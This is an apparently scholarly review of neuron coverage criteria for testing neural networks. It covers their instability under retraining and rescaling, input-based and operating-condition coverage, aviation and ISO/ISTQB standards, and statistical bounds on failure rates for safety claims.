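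Suppose a block has 100 neurons, an ordinary query activates about 30 of them, and the suite has already covered neurons 1 to 60. A jailbreak activates only neurons 1 to 10. A detector that counts active neurons can flag it easily because 10 is far below 30, but coverage stays at 60%. A harmless question on a new subject activates 30 neurons, five of them not yet covered. The detector does not flag it, but coverage rises to 65%.

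Zhou and colleagues also tried a rule that marks a query as worth testing if it adds more coverage than the average paraphrase. The rule separated 500 paraphrases from 500 jailbreaks with 84% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model. However, the sample contained no new harmless questions, many of which might also have passed the threshold.

Even a perfect attack detector would be little help in judging whether a test suite is adequate. If a suite contained 500 slight variants of one jailbreak, the detector would flag all 500 but would not show that every other kind of attack was missing.

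## Does coverage stay comparable when the network is trained again?

After a programmer corrects one line of an ordinary program, the record of which tests ran the other lines still holds, so the tester has to rerun only the tests that reach the corrected line.

Coverage results for a neural network don't carry over when it is retrained. The same neuron may respond to curved strokes in the old version and to something unrelated in the new one. For this reason, Byun (2022) argues in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* that retraining invalidates any earlier coverage analysis.

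Retraining happens often. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl describe teams that train and evaluate a network on new data every day, and automatic searches that train a network hundreds of times to find good settings. Testing also leads to retraining. Vekariya and colleagues trained their networks further on the failing images their search found, so the coverage scores from the search apply to the networks as they were before that training.

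When a network is retrained, a tester can carry over a coverage percentage, such as a target of 90%, and the list of units that no test has exercised.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Some changes to a network's weights don't affect its outputs. If such a change alters a coverage score, the score must depend on more than the network's input-output behavior.

The simplest change is to reorder the neurons of a layer. If a developer swaps neurons 1 and 3 and moves all their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the next layer adds up the same products in a different order, so the network gives the same output for every input. A layer of 120 neurons has 120! possible orders, a number with 199 digits, and nothing makes training from a new random start produce the same order twice.

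Reordering doesn't affect the percentages, because the criteria count or add up neurons without regard to their position. But it makes the old list of uncovered neurons useless. If the old report lists neuron 2 as uncovered, that neuron may now be in another position, and the tests may thoroughly exercise the one that replaced it.

Rescaling does more damage. For any positive number $b$, the ReLU function satisfies

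$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b\,z) = b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

A developer can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The neuron's output is now ten times as large, but the next layer receives the same values as before, so the network gives the same answer to every input.

A layer of three neurons might have activations of 1, 2 and 4 on some input. Min-max scaling turns them into 0, 0.33 and 1, so neuron coverage (NC) at a threshold of 0.25 is two of three. If the developer multiplies the third neuron's output by 10, the activations become 1, 2 and 40, and the scaled values become 0, 0.03 and 1. NC falls to one of three because the second neuron no longer counts as covered, although its output hasn't changed.

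Many language models don't use ReLU, but a similar change works for them. In Llama-2, a feed-forward neuron passes one weighted sum through a curved function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Multiplying the second sum by 10 and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by 10 leaves every answer the same.

### Which criteria survive rescaling

The table shows whether each criterion's score stays the same when a developer rescales every neuron in a ReLU layer by the same factor, or only one neuron.

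| Criterion | Whole layer rescaled | One neuron rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| NC on raw activations, threshold above 0 | can change | can change |
| NC with min-max scaling | same | can change |
| Top-k coverage and top-k patterns | same | can change |
| NeuraL Coverage (NLC) | changes | changes |
| Distance-based surprise, measured on that layer | same | can change |
| Surprise based on Mahalanobis distance | same | same |
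| KMNC, NBC and SNAC with recomputed ranges | same | same |
| Sign-sign coverage | same | same |

Rescaling a neuron's activations does not change K-multisection coverage (KMNC), because its sections scale with the activations. The limits used by neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) also scale, but only if the tester runs the training data through the new version. Suppose a neuron's upper limit was 5 in the old version. After rescaling by 10, an ordinary activation of 4 becomes 40, and a tester who kept the old limit would count it as a covered corner case.

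Top-k coverage does not stay comparable because it ranks neurons against each other. Suppose two inputs give activations of (1, 2, 4) and (5, 2, 4). With $k = 1$, they cover neurons 3 and 1, so coverage is two of three neurons. Multiplying neuron 3's activations by 10 makes it the most active neuron for both inputs, and coverage falls to one of three.

Rescaling a single neuron can distort NLC badly. If two independent neurons each have a variance of 1 and one is multiplied by 10, NLC rises from 0.5 to 25.25. The determinant that Kim and colleagues propose as a replacement rises a hundredfold, but it rises by the same factor for every test suite, so the ratio between two suites measured on the same layer stays the same. With NLC, rescaling can reverse the order of two suites because the rescaled neuron gets more weight in the sum.

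Distance-based surprise can change a lot when a neuron is rescaled. Suppose a new input has a trace of (0, 0), the nearest training trace with the same answer is (3, 0), and the nearest trace to that one with a different answer is (3, 6). The surprise is 3/6, or 0.5. After the first neuron is rescaled by 10, the training traces are (30, 0) and (30, 6), and the surprise is 30/6, or 5. With an upper bound of 2, this input would no longer count toward surprise coverage. The likelihood-based measure also changes, because stretching one axis spreads the training traces out and lowers their density.

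Mahalanobis distance avoids the problem by measuring how far an activation lies from the average relative to the usual spread. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, list a form of surprise built on it. For a layer with average activations $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ on the training data, the distance of a trace $a$ is

$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

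If a single neuron's activations have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, an activation of 4 has a distance of 2. Rescaling by 10 changes the average to 20, the standard deviation to 10 and the activation to 40, so the distance is still 2.

These calculations show which scores depend on arbitrary features of the weights, but not how much the scores vary in practice. A factor of 10 between two training runs is unlikely, because developers usually penalize large weights during training, which pushes each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights toward a similar size. A score that passes the test can still change, because a second training run can produce neurons that respond to different things and aren't just reordered or rescaled versions of the old ones.

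### A precedent from weight metrics

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, use the same reasoning against scores that rate a layer from its weights alone. Some researchers use these scores to judge how well a network has trained. The paper shows that all but one of the scores it lists can be made arbitrarily high or low, without changing a ReLU network's outputs, by scaling one layer up and the next down.

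The exception is $\alpha$, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues calculated from a layer's weights tail off. Its supporters regard values between 2 and 6 as a sign of good training. To test this, the researchers trained 100 small networks to read digits, then reset single layers to their weights from before training. Many networks kept their accuracy after a middle layer was reset, but $\alpha$ left the 2 to 6 range. When the researchers gave a layer new random weights, some networks lost much of their accuracy while $\alpha$ stayed around 5.

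The experiment suggests a useful check for coverage criteria, although it doesn't measure coverage, which requires running inputs. If a tester can reset a layer without affecting accuracy, the layer's activations will still change, so the score may change under any criterion that counts its neurons, even though the network is just as accurate.

### How much training runs differ

Networks trained in the same way can differ considerably in accuracy. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained each of several image classifiers 16 times with identical settings. For LeNet-5, four of the 16 runs failed, with accuracy below 20%. Among the runs that did not fail, the largest accuracy gap was 10.8 percentage points, between LeNet-1 networks that scored 87.8% and 98.6%.

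Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, did not make the runs identical. Software libraries load data in parallel, pick whichever algorithm runs fastest at the time, and add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. When only these factors varied, 16 copies of a larger network scored between 77.3% and 80.2% on CIFAR-100, and their accuracy on photographs of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The camel figures match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so there may have been few camel photographs.

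Pham and colleagues didn't measure coverage, and the software they used is now old. Still, if identical training can produce one network that recognizes most camels and another that misses most of them, there is little reason to expect the two to have the same uncovered neurons.

In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured coverage on ten networks of different depth and design. They used 10,000 digit images for the LeNet networks and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for the others. The table gives some of their results as percentages.

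| Network | NC at 0.75 | NC at 0.9 | KMNC, 1,000 sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 60.2 |
| LeNet-5 | 67.1 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| VGG-16 | 45.8 | 19.6 | 85.5 |
| VGG-19 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.4 | 43.1 | 82.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.9 | 20.4 | 82.0 |

Replacing VGG-16 with ResNet-50 and keeping the same photographs would raise NC at 0.75 by 13 points and lower KMNC by 3.5, without making the tests any better or worse. Li and colleagues conclude that coverage falls as networks get deeper, but NC rises with depth in their own LeNet results. They give one figure per setting, so the table can't show how much of each difference would remain after retraining.

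The LeNet-1 results for NC at 0.75 and for KMNC with 10 and 1,000 sections match, to a tenth of a point, those Usman and colleagues published in 2022. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree so closely on KMNC with 1,000 sections, because it is a count over tens of thousands of sections. Both groups probably measured the same published copy of the network, in which case their agreement is no evidence that coverage is stable when the network is retrained.

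Ma and colleagues tested a different copy of LeNet-1. With 10,000 sections, they got a KMNC of 37.3% on the standard test images, and Li and colleagues got 35.4%. The scores are only two points apart, although the groups also seem to have counted the network's neurons differently. But Ma and colleagues reported an NBC about 50 times that of Usman and colleagues. A more likely cause than rescaling is that NBC depends on each neuron's most extreme training activations, which a few unusual images or a difference in how the groups prepared their data could shift. Rescaling doesn't change NBC when each network has its own limits.

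Coverage also changes when developers retrain a network to make it more robust, but in no consistent direction. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) compares the neuron coverage of networks that find people in images before and after retraining. Coverage fell in most of the networks and rose in some, and these changes did not correspond to changes in robustness. A tester therefore could not tell from a drop in coverage after an update whether the network had improved.

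Few studies appear to have directly measured how neuron criteria vary between random seeds. The closest is *Neural Expansion* (2026), which measures a different quantity called ray coverage. For a given test image, this is the share of training images in the predicted class that can be joined to the test image by a straight line along which the network's answer doesn't change. Over five seeds, ray coverage stayed between 88.8% and 89.0% for one digit-recognition network and between 96.7% and 97.0% for another. Changing the training algorithm had a larger effect on the first network, raising its score from 89.0% to 93.0%.

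Ray coverage depends only on the network's answers, so reordering or rescaling neurons can't affect it. Its stability shows that different training runs can produce networks that behave alike, but not that their neurons are alike, which would have to be true for NC or KMNC to stay comparable.

### Finding the same unit again

A tester might be able to keep using the list of gaps after retraining by matching units between versions. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) does this for the learned features of sparse autoencoders. It records which inputs activate each feature and treats two features as the same if the Jaccard index of their input sets is high enough.

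The researchers trained autoencoders on two audio models, Whisper and HuBERT. When they retrained an autoencoder on the same model with a new seed, more than 50% of the features recurred. Up to half of a list of uncovered features could therefore lose its meaning when a tester repeats the analysis, even if the audio model has not changed. The features of Whisper did not align with those of HuBERT, but these models differ in training data and purpose, so comparing them is a much harder case than comparing two versions of one model.

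A tester could match neurons between versions by comparing the inputs that activate them, but a coverage gap is a unit that no test input activates, so there are no test inputs to compare. The tester would need a separate, larger set of inputs that does activate the missing units, and would have to keep that set the same for every version.

### Several training runs, several test suites

Measuring how much retraining matters requires an experiment with at least two test suites and several training runs. Let $C_{ij}$ be the coverage of suite $i$ on run $j$, and split it into parts:

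$$C_{ij} = m + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is the effect of the suite, $r_j$ is the effect of the training run, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains, including any tendency of a particular run to favor a particular suite. If a tester compares two suites on the same run, $r_j$ cancels:

$$C_{2j} - C_{1j} = (s_2 - s_1) + (e_{2j} - e_{1j})$$

In this invented example, a tester measures two suites on four training runs, with results in percent:

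| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite 1 | 62 | 55 | 68 | 59 | 61 |
| Suite 2 | 66 | 60 | 71 | 63 | 65 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Coverage of the same suite differs by up to 13 points between runs, three times the average gap between the suites. An absolute target of 60% would be unreliable here, since suite 1 meets it on runs 1 and 3 and misses it on runs 2 and 4. But suite 2 scores 3 to 5 points higher than suite 1 on every run, so the criterion still ranks the suites reliably. A developer could use it to choose between suites for the current version of the network, but could not assume that a percentage from this version applies to the next.

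If the difference changed sign from run to run, even the paired comparison would fail. The results therefore need to include both the spread between runs and the spread of the differences.

The test suites should be equal in size, and at least one should have a known gap, such as a missing class, so the tester can check whether the criterion detects it on every run. The tester should recompute activation limits for each run and exclude runs that failed to train, by a rule chosen in advance. Separate rounds should vary the seed, the training data and the network's design, because coverage could be stable under a new seed and still change sharply when the developers add a layer.

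Five runs give only a rough estimate of how much coverage scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be almost three times the value measured from five runs, compared with about one and a half times for 16 runs. Training 16 times is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. A tester could instead fine-tune one language model 16 times, which would measure the variation between updates but not between models trained from scratch.

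### Coverage of inputs alone

Another way to keep coverage comparable is to measure it without the network under test. In software testing, criteria that use only a program's inputs or specification are called black-box criteria. Photographs have no specification, so Byun and colleagues build a substitute from the training data. They train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a separate network that compresses each image into a few numbers and can turn such numbers back into an image.

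Their criterion, manifold combination coverage, cuts each of the $d$ numbers into $k$ intervals that hold equal shares of the training data. This makes $k^d$ cells, and coverage is the share of cells that at least one test image reaches. In one example with two numbers and ten intervals each, 45 handwritten digits reached 34 of the 100 cells. The researchers had deliberately left out all 2s and 6s, and some of the empty cells were where those digits belonged. The VAE could produce an image for an empty cell, so the tester could see what kind of input was missing.

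The network under test isn't used to calculate this coverage, so the percentage and the list of gaps stay the same however many times developers retrain it. Dola and colleagues use a related method and state that their score has the same property.

Byun and colleagues built test suites by adding an image from a large pool whenever it raised coverage, then measured the share of images that exposed errors in nine networks. Their criterion did no better than random picking in the two classification tasks, but much better in the steering task. For one steering network, 46.7% of the images the criterion picked exposed errors, compared with 16.0% of random ones. The steering pool came from different driving conditions than the training data, which gave an advantage to a criterion that favors unfamiliar inputs.

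In these experiments, ranking inputs by how uncertain the network was about them usually found more errors than any coverage criterion. But the ranking depends on the network, so a tester has to repeat it for every new version.

Dividing seven numbers into six intervals each creates so many cells (279,936) that 10,000 images can reach at most 3.6% of them. Dola and colleagues instead count combinations of three numbers at a time, with 20 intervals per number, and leave out combinations that are practically impossible under the VAE's model of the data. They also discard test inputs that don't resemble the training data, so that random dots can't raise the score.

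They report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between their coverage and the number of inputs that expose errors. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because each suite in a series contained all of the previous one, so both numbers could only rise. Almost any two quantities that grow together will rank the suites in the same order. A better test would compare different suites of the same size.

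A stronger result comes from images of simple shapes, where the researchers knew every feature in advance. In 585 of 750 comparisons, adding inputs with a new feature raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many inputs with no new feature. They trained each VAE ten times for this experiment, and the pattern held across the runs.

Coverage still depends on the choice of VAE, so some instability remains. For CIFAR-10, Dola and colleagues tried four VAEs, which used between 11 and 63 numbers to describe an image. The number of targets ranged from 1.3 million to 318 million before impossible combinations were removed, and coverage of the same test images differed clearly from one VAE to another. A tester can keep the VAE fixed while the network changes, but this works only while the data stay the same. If developers add night scenes to the training set, the old VAE can't represent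 them properly, and the filter may reject them as unrealistic. Once the tester trains a new VAE, the old percentages and list of gaps can't be carried over.

The filter also took about three hours for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, over 99% of the total running time. A faster filter cut the total from 11,047 to 893 seconds, but it uses a classifier's confidence scores. If that classifier is the network under test, the coverage score depends on the network again.

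*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes another model-independent approach, which uses a separate network to extract features from images and scores how diverse those features are over the whole suite. The best of these diversity scores was far better at revealing faults than existing coverage criteria and took less time to compute. Coverage did not correlate with diversity. As with a VAE, the feature extractor has to stay fixed for the scores to remain comparable.

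Black-box scores stay comparable because they contain no information about the network. If a retrained digit reader begins to misread every 7 with a crossbar, the test suite's input coverage stays the same, whether the suite contains one such 7 or 50. Only running the tests again would reveal the fault, and if the suite has a single crossed 7, the tester may take the failure for an isolated mistake. Criteria based on the network's activations could in principle direct more tests to a region where the new version behaves differently, but a tester can trust that signal only after measuring how much the score varies between training runs.

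## Can coverage support a safety or security claim?

An assurance claim is a statement, backed by argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Code coverage is an established part of such claims for aircraft software. Sun and colleagues modeled their criteria for neuron pairs on the aviation coverage rule, and they wanted tests of neural networks to support safety arguments too. Coverage can support those arguments only if it can serve the same role for neural networks as it does for aircraft software.

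### What coverage does in aircraft software

DO-178C is the guidance that aviation authorities accept for airborne software. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause. Developers must show statement coverage at Level C, add decision coverage (close to branch coverage) at Level B, and add modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft.

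The testers derive inputs and expected results from the requirements, which state what the software must do, rather than from the code. They then measure which parts of the code these tests exercised.

Suppose a jet may use reverse thrust only if the left or right wheel is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Four tests can achieve MC/DC for this rule, while testing every combination of the three conditions takes eight.

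| Test | Left wheel on ground | Right wheel on ground | Lever pulled | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the left wheel, tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheel, and tests 1 and 4 only in the lever. The outcome changes within each pair.

If the tests never include a landing on the right wheel alone, the coverage report shows that the right-wheel condition has not yet changed the outcome by itself, and the testers have to explain why. If they overlooked a case that the requirements describe, they add a test. If the programmer added a sensible condition that the requirements omit, the engineers add it to the requirements. If the condition is a leftover that serves no purpose, the programmer removes it. If the code is there on purpose but switched off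 on this aircraft, the developers must show that it can't run by accident.

Coverage can't detect code that the programmer forgot to write. If the program is missing the lever condition, the tests can still cover all the code that is there, but the test for the lever requirement will fail. Certification therefore needs both the requirements and the coverage measurement.

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) admits in its *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (2021) that there is little objective evidence for how effective even statement and decision coverage are, after more than 50 years of use. This is a fair defense of neuron coverage against critics who demand proof. But the lack of evidence does less harm in aviation, because every coverage gap there leads to a definite action.

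### What an uncovered neuron points to

Requirements don't specify what individual neurons should do, so a tester who finds an uncovered neuron can't use them to decide which of several possible explanations is correct.

| Why no test covers the neuron | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The tests lack a kind of input that the network will meet in use | Add such inputs |
| The threshold is higher than the neuron's output ever gets in normal use | Change the threshold |
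| The neuron outputs zero for every realistic input | Ignore or delete it |
| The neuron responds to a hidden trigger from poisoned training data | Treat it as a security fault |

To tell these apart, the tester can search the training data for inputs that activate the neuron and look for what they share. If no training input activates it, a program can generate an artificial one that does, but that input may look like noise, and the tester may learn nothing from it.

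Deleting an uncovered neuron is informative only with ReLU and a coverage threshold of 0. In that case the neuron's output was exactly zero on every test, so deleting it can't change any test result. Deletion may also remove a hidden trigger, unless the attacker trained the trigger into neurons that ordinary inputs use too. At a threshold of 0.5, an uncovered neuron may have contributed to many correct answers.

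The number of gaps is another obstacle. ResNet-50 has 94,059 neurons, so 95% coverage leaves about 4,700 to explain. The network also has nothing equivalent to the missing lever condition. If it never learned to handle fog, there may be no "fog neuron" for the report to list as uncovered.

### Neuron coverage in standards and guidance

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published guidelines on testing AI systems in TR 29119-11 (ISO/IEC, 2020). The guidelines list six measures: neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage. TR 29119-11 is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements.

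The consultancy Johner Institute, in *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software*, objects that the ISO/IEC guidelines don't explain how valid coverage metrics are for different kinds of input or network. It also points out that the guidelines count a neuron as activated when its output exceeds zero, which is always true of a sigmoid neuron because its output is between 0 and 1. One input would therefore cover every neuron in a sigmoid network.

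According to ISTQB's 2021 syllabus, which includes five measures, neuron coverage (NC) at a threshold of zero is most useful as an alarm when a test suite fails to reach 100%. The syllabus defines sign-sign coverage differently from Sun and colleagues, who originally required the other neurons in the earlier layer to keep their state. The syllabus applies this condition to the later layer instead, so a tester who learned the criterion from it would calculate a different score.

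The current version of the *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) keeps only NC, k-multisection coverage (KMNC) and neuron boundary coverage (NBC). It recommends the metrics for finding parts of a model that tests have not reached, but adds that coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a network will handle real-world variation and that few commercial tools support the metrics. The passage no longer mentions that evidence is scarce, although several of the studies with evidence against NC appeared after the first version.

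The new syllabus also redefines NBC as the share of neurons that go above their training maximum or below their training minimum, while Ma and colleagues count each neuron's two limits separately. If two of four neurons exceed their upper limits and none falls below its lower limit, NBC is 25% under the original definition and 50% under the syllabus's.

Two other ISO/IEC documents do not emphasize coverage. TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), on the robustness of neural networks, describes statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its table of contents has no entry for coverage. TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) bases the choice of tests on the system's risks. It reserves ordinary structural techniques for the code beneath the model, because they do not test the model as a whole, and covers specialist coverage measures in a separate clause.

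| Document | Status in 2026 | Treatment of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Published 2020, latest review closed | Describes six neural measures, requires none |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published 2021 | No heading on coverage |
| ISTQB syllabus 1.0 | English exams end in April 2027, others in October 2027 | Describes five neural measures, stresses scarce evidence |
| Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, syllabus 2.0 | Current since April 2026 | Describes three neural measures as an aid to testers |
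| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | Code-level techniques for code, a clause on specialist measures |

Aviation rules for machine learning are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that the consultation on the first proposal lasted three months.

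The work builds on EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Under this concept paper, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. G-34/WG-114, a joint committee of the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE, has been drafting a separate process standard for aviation products with machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and AI in cars. It calls for an assurance argument that connects safety requirements to evidence. AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and each produces part of a safety case. A coverage score could be one piece of evidence in such an argument, but the developer would have to justify which claim it supports.

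York's practical guidance on checking a trained model relies on proof. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe tools that take an input and a distance $\delta$ and either prove that every input within that distance gets the same answer or return a counterexample. A related technique groups training inputs with the same label and proves larger regions safe. These guarantees apply only inside the proven regions, but they include untested inputs there, for which coverage offers no guarantee.

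The companies that build the most capable language models appear not to rely on coverage in their published safety arguments. Their system cards, which document a model's testing before release, mostly report how the model behaves, including the share of harmful requests it refuses, the results of attacks by hired testers, and its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

### From 95% coverage to "safe"

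An assurance claim based on coverage needs support for each step of its argument. Arguing that the tests reach 95% coverage, so the network is adequately tested and therefore safe, leaves out some of those steps.

| Step | What it assumes | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The suite reaches 95% coverage | The figure reflects the tests and not arbitrary settings | Effects of the threshold and of rescaling neurons |
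| It therefore exercises 95% of what matters | The units stand for behavior relevant to the task | Whether the score stays the same when the meaning does |
| It would therefore have exposed most faults | Failures are concentrated where tests have not been | Whether the score responds to failures more than to noise |
| The network now has few faults | Repairs worked, and the score applies to the repaired version | Whether the score stays comparable after retraining |
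| The network is safe in use | Test inputs resemble real ones, and the remaining failures are tolerable | None of the three validity tests |

The second step fails for NBC, which rose by about 20 percentage points when Ren and colleagues added harmless noise. Guo and colleagues identify the third and central step as the assumption underlying coverage-guided testing, and they list the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. Yet many of the tools they survey can stop once coverage reaches a preset level, and a developer who uses that stopping rule accepts the third step without evidence.

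The fourth step fails if the developer retrains the network to repair it, because the 95% then applies to a version that nobody intends to use.

A criterion could pass all three validity tests and still not support a safety or security claim. Even if a score perfectly ranked test suites by the number of faults they expose, the developer would still have to run a high-scoring suite, count the failures, and estimate how often such failures would occur in use and how much harm they would do. Safety also depends on the rest of the system. For example, a car's radar might detect an obstacle that its camera's neural network missed.

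### What 10,000 tests without a failure show

A statistical claim avoids the intermediate steps. If a network fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it meets in use, the chance that $n$ independent inputs from the same source all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a network is tested on 10,000 inputs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a run without failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.047%. The calculation doesn't use any information about the network's neurons.

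Coverage does not bound a network's failure rate. Two networks could each reach 95% coverage on a suite of 10,000 inputs, one with no failures and the other with 2,000. The coverage score can't replace the failure count in the formula for such a bound, and it adds nothing to that formula.

Searching for high coverage can even invalidate a statistical claim about the failure rate. If a program alters images until they activate new neurons, the resulting suite no longer represents the inputs the network will receive in use, so a 4% failure rate on the suite doesn't imply a 4% failure rate in use. Similarly, 10,000 noisy versions of 100 photographs are closer to 100 independent tests than to 10,000, and 100 independent tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3%. Yet these noisy versions can raise KMNC more than 10,000 real photographs do.

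A bound of 0.03% may also be far too weak. If a camera sends a network 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a 0.03% failure rate would mean about 11 wrong answers an hour. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the failure rates that different fields tolerate. The last column of the table applies the formula above to some of them.

| Field | Highest tolerable failure rate | Testing without failure needed for 95% confidence |
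|---|---|---|
| Rarely used safety part, lowest of four integrity levels | 1 in 10 uses | 29 uses |
| Rarely used safety part, highest level | 1 in 10,000 uses | about 30,000 uses |
| Road vehicle | 1 in 100 million driving hours | about 300 million hours |
| Key aircraft component | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | about 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is more than 340,000 years, so no developer can establish the aviation figure by testing alone. This is the best argument for using indirect evidence such as coverage. Certification therefore also relies on how carefully the developers worked, and coverage is one check on their care. This check works in DO-178C because the tests are based on requirements. Without an equivalent of those requirements, neuron coverage is evidence of activity inside the network but gives little reason to believe the developer worked carefully.

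Security claims are even harder to support because attackers don't draw inputs at random. If a chat model produces harmful content for 0.03% of prompts, someone who automatically tries 10,000 random variants has about a 95% chance of at least one success, and someone who learns from each attempt will probably need fewer. Neither a random sample with no failures nor a high coverage score limits what such a search can find. The proofs that Grese and Pasareanu describe do set a limit for small changes to an input.

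### Blind spots that the test set shares

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that a test set from the same collection as the training data is not a random sample of what the network will see, because someone first gathered the images by searching the web or taking photographs. When researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image collections, networks performed much worse on the new sets.

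More images from the same source don't solve this. Goldman and Tsotsos allow exceptions, such as a hospital that tests a network on every X-ray it took in one year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, that set can serve as a random sample, but only for that hospital.

Another example is a network that recognizes a ship by the water around it. If every ship in the collection is at sea, the test images show the same mixture of ships and waves as the training images, so the network gets them right and the tests exercise the neurons that respond to ships and waves. NC can be high, and KMNC can approach 100% because its ranges come from training images in the same collection. The network then misses a ship in dry dock. Neither accuracy nor coverage reveals this weakness beforehand, because the training and test data contain no such scene.

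This is the strongest objection to using coverage in a safety claim, and better units don't remove it. A learned feature for "ship" would be active on every ship in the test set whether the network had learned to recognize hulls or waves. Adding a picture of a dry dock might raise boundary coverage, but someone would first have to think of it. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues also warn that a network can have the correct activations for the wrong reasons.

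Goldman and Tsotsos recommend that evaluators examine how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy. Coverage metrics look inside the network, but they measure whether a unit was active, not why the network used it. A tester could learn more about the reason by replacing the water in a ship photograph with concrete and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Coverage of operating conditions

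A developer can also measure coverage outside the network, over the conditions in which the system must work. EASA's guidance starts from a list of these conditions, called the operational design domain. For a camera that helps pilots land, the list might include three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and five types of runway, which make 60 combinations. Coverage is the share of combinations tested, perhaps with a minimum number of tests for each.

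A gap in this list is easy to interpret. If there are no tests for a short runway at night in rain, the team knows what to film next, whereas an uncovered neuron may not give them that information. The list also stays the same when developers retrain the network. It serves the same role as the requirements in DO-178C, because people write it from what the system has to do and not from what the network learned. It can therefore expose the fog problem, where the network has learned nothing about fog and so has no corresponding unit to leave uncovered.

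If the team divides its 10,000 tests equally among the 60 combinations on the list, each gets about 167, and a run with no failures bounds the failure rate for any one combination only at about 1.8%. Drawing the 10,000 tests at random from normal operation gives a strong bound on the overall failure rate but can miss a high failure rate in rare conditions. If 1% of landings take place at night in rain, a 3% failure rate in those landings adds only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate.

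Operating-condition coverage also has gaps, because it includes only the conditions the team thought to list, and the list may omit a case such as a ship out of the water. A combination of conditions with 167 clean tests can still contain adversarial examples, and dividing the conditions more finely quickly produces more combinations than anyone can test. Byun and colleagues' input coverage learns its categories from data, so it needs no list, but it has the same gaps as the data.

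### Limited uses that hold up

Neuron coverage fits best as a check on tests already written from the operating conditions, the same order used in aviation. After writing those tests, a team would measure which units they don't activate. For each gap, or a random sample if there are thousands, someone would look for realistic inputs that activate the unit. If most of these inputs showed snow and none of the tests did, the team would have found a missing condition as well as a missing test. The team could then make a narrow claim that a reviewer can check: on this version of the network and with these settings, the testers found these gaps and dealt with them in these ways.

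Coverage may also help to compare two test suites of equal size on one fixed network, where differences between training runs don't matter. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that some of the metrics were useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is, but the same metrics were not robust enough in a second analysis, which checked for invariance.

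A monitor can also use the activation limits behind NBC while the system is running. It can compare each new input's neuron activations with the training ranges and hand control to a person when too many fall outside them. The check applies to one input at a time and doesn't depend on any claim about how thorough a test suite is.

The monitor needs an alarm threshold that suits the size of the network. An ordinary input from the same source as the 60,000 training images has at most about a 1 in 60,000 chance of exceeding a given neuron's training maximum. In a network of 268 neurons, fewer than 0.5% of ordinary inputs would exceed any maximum. In a network of 94,059 neurons, an ordinary input could exceed between one and two maximums on average, so an alarm triggered by a single exceedance would go off far too often.

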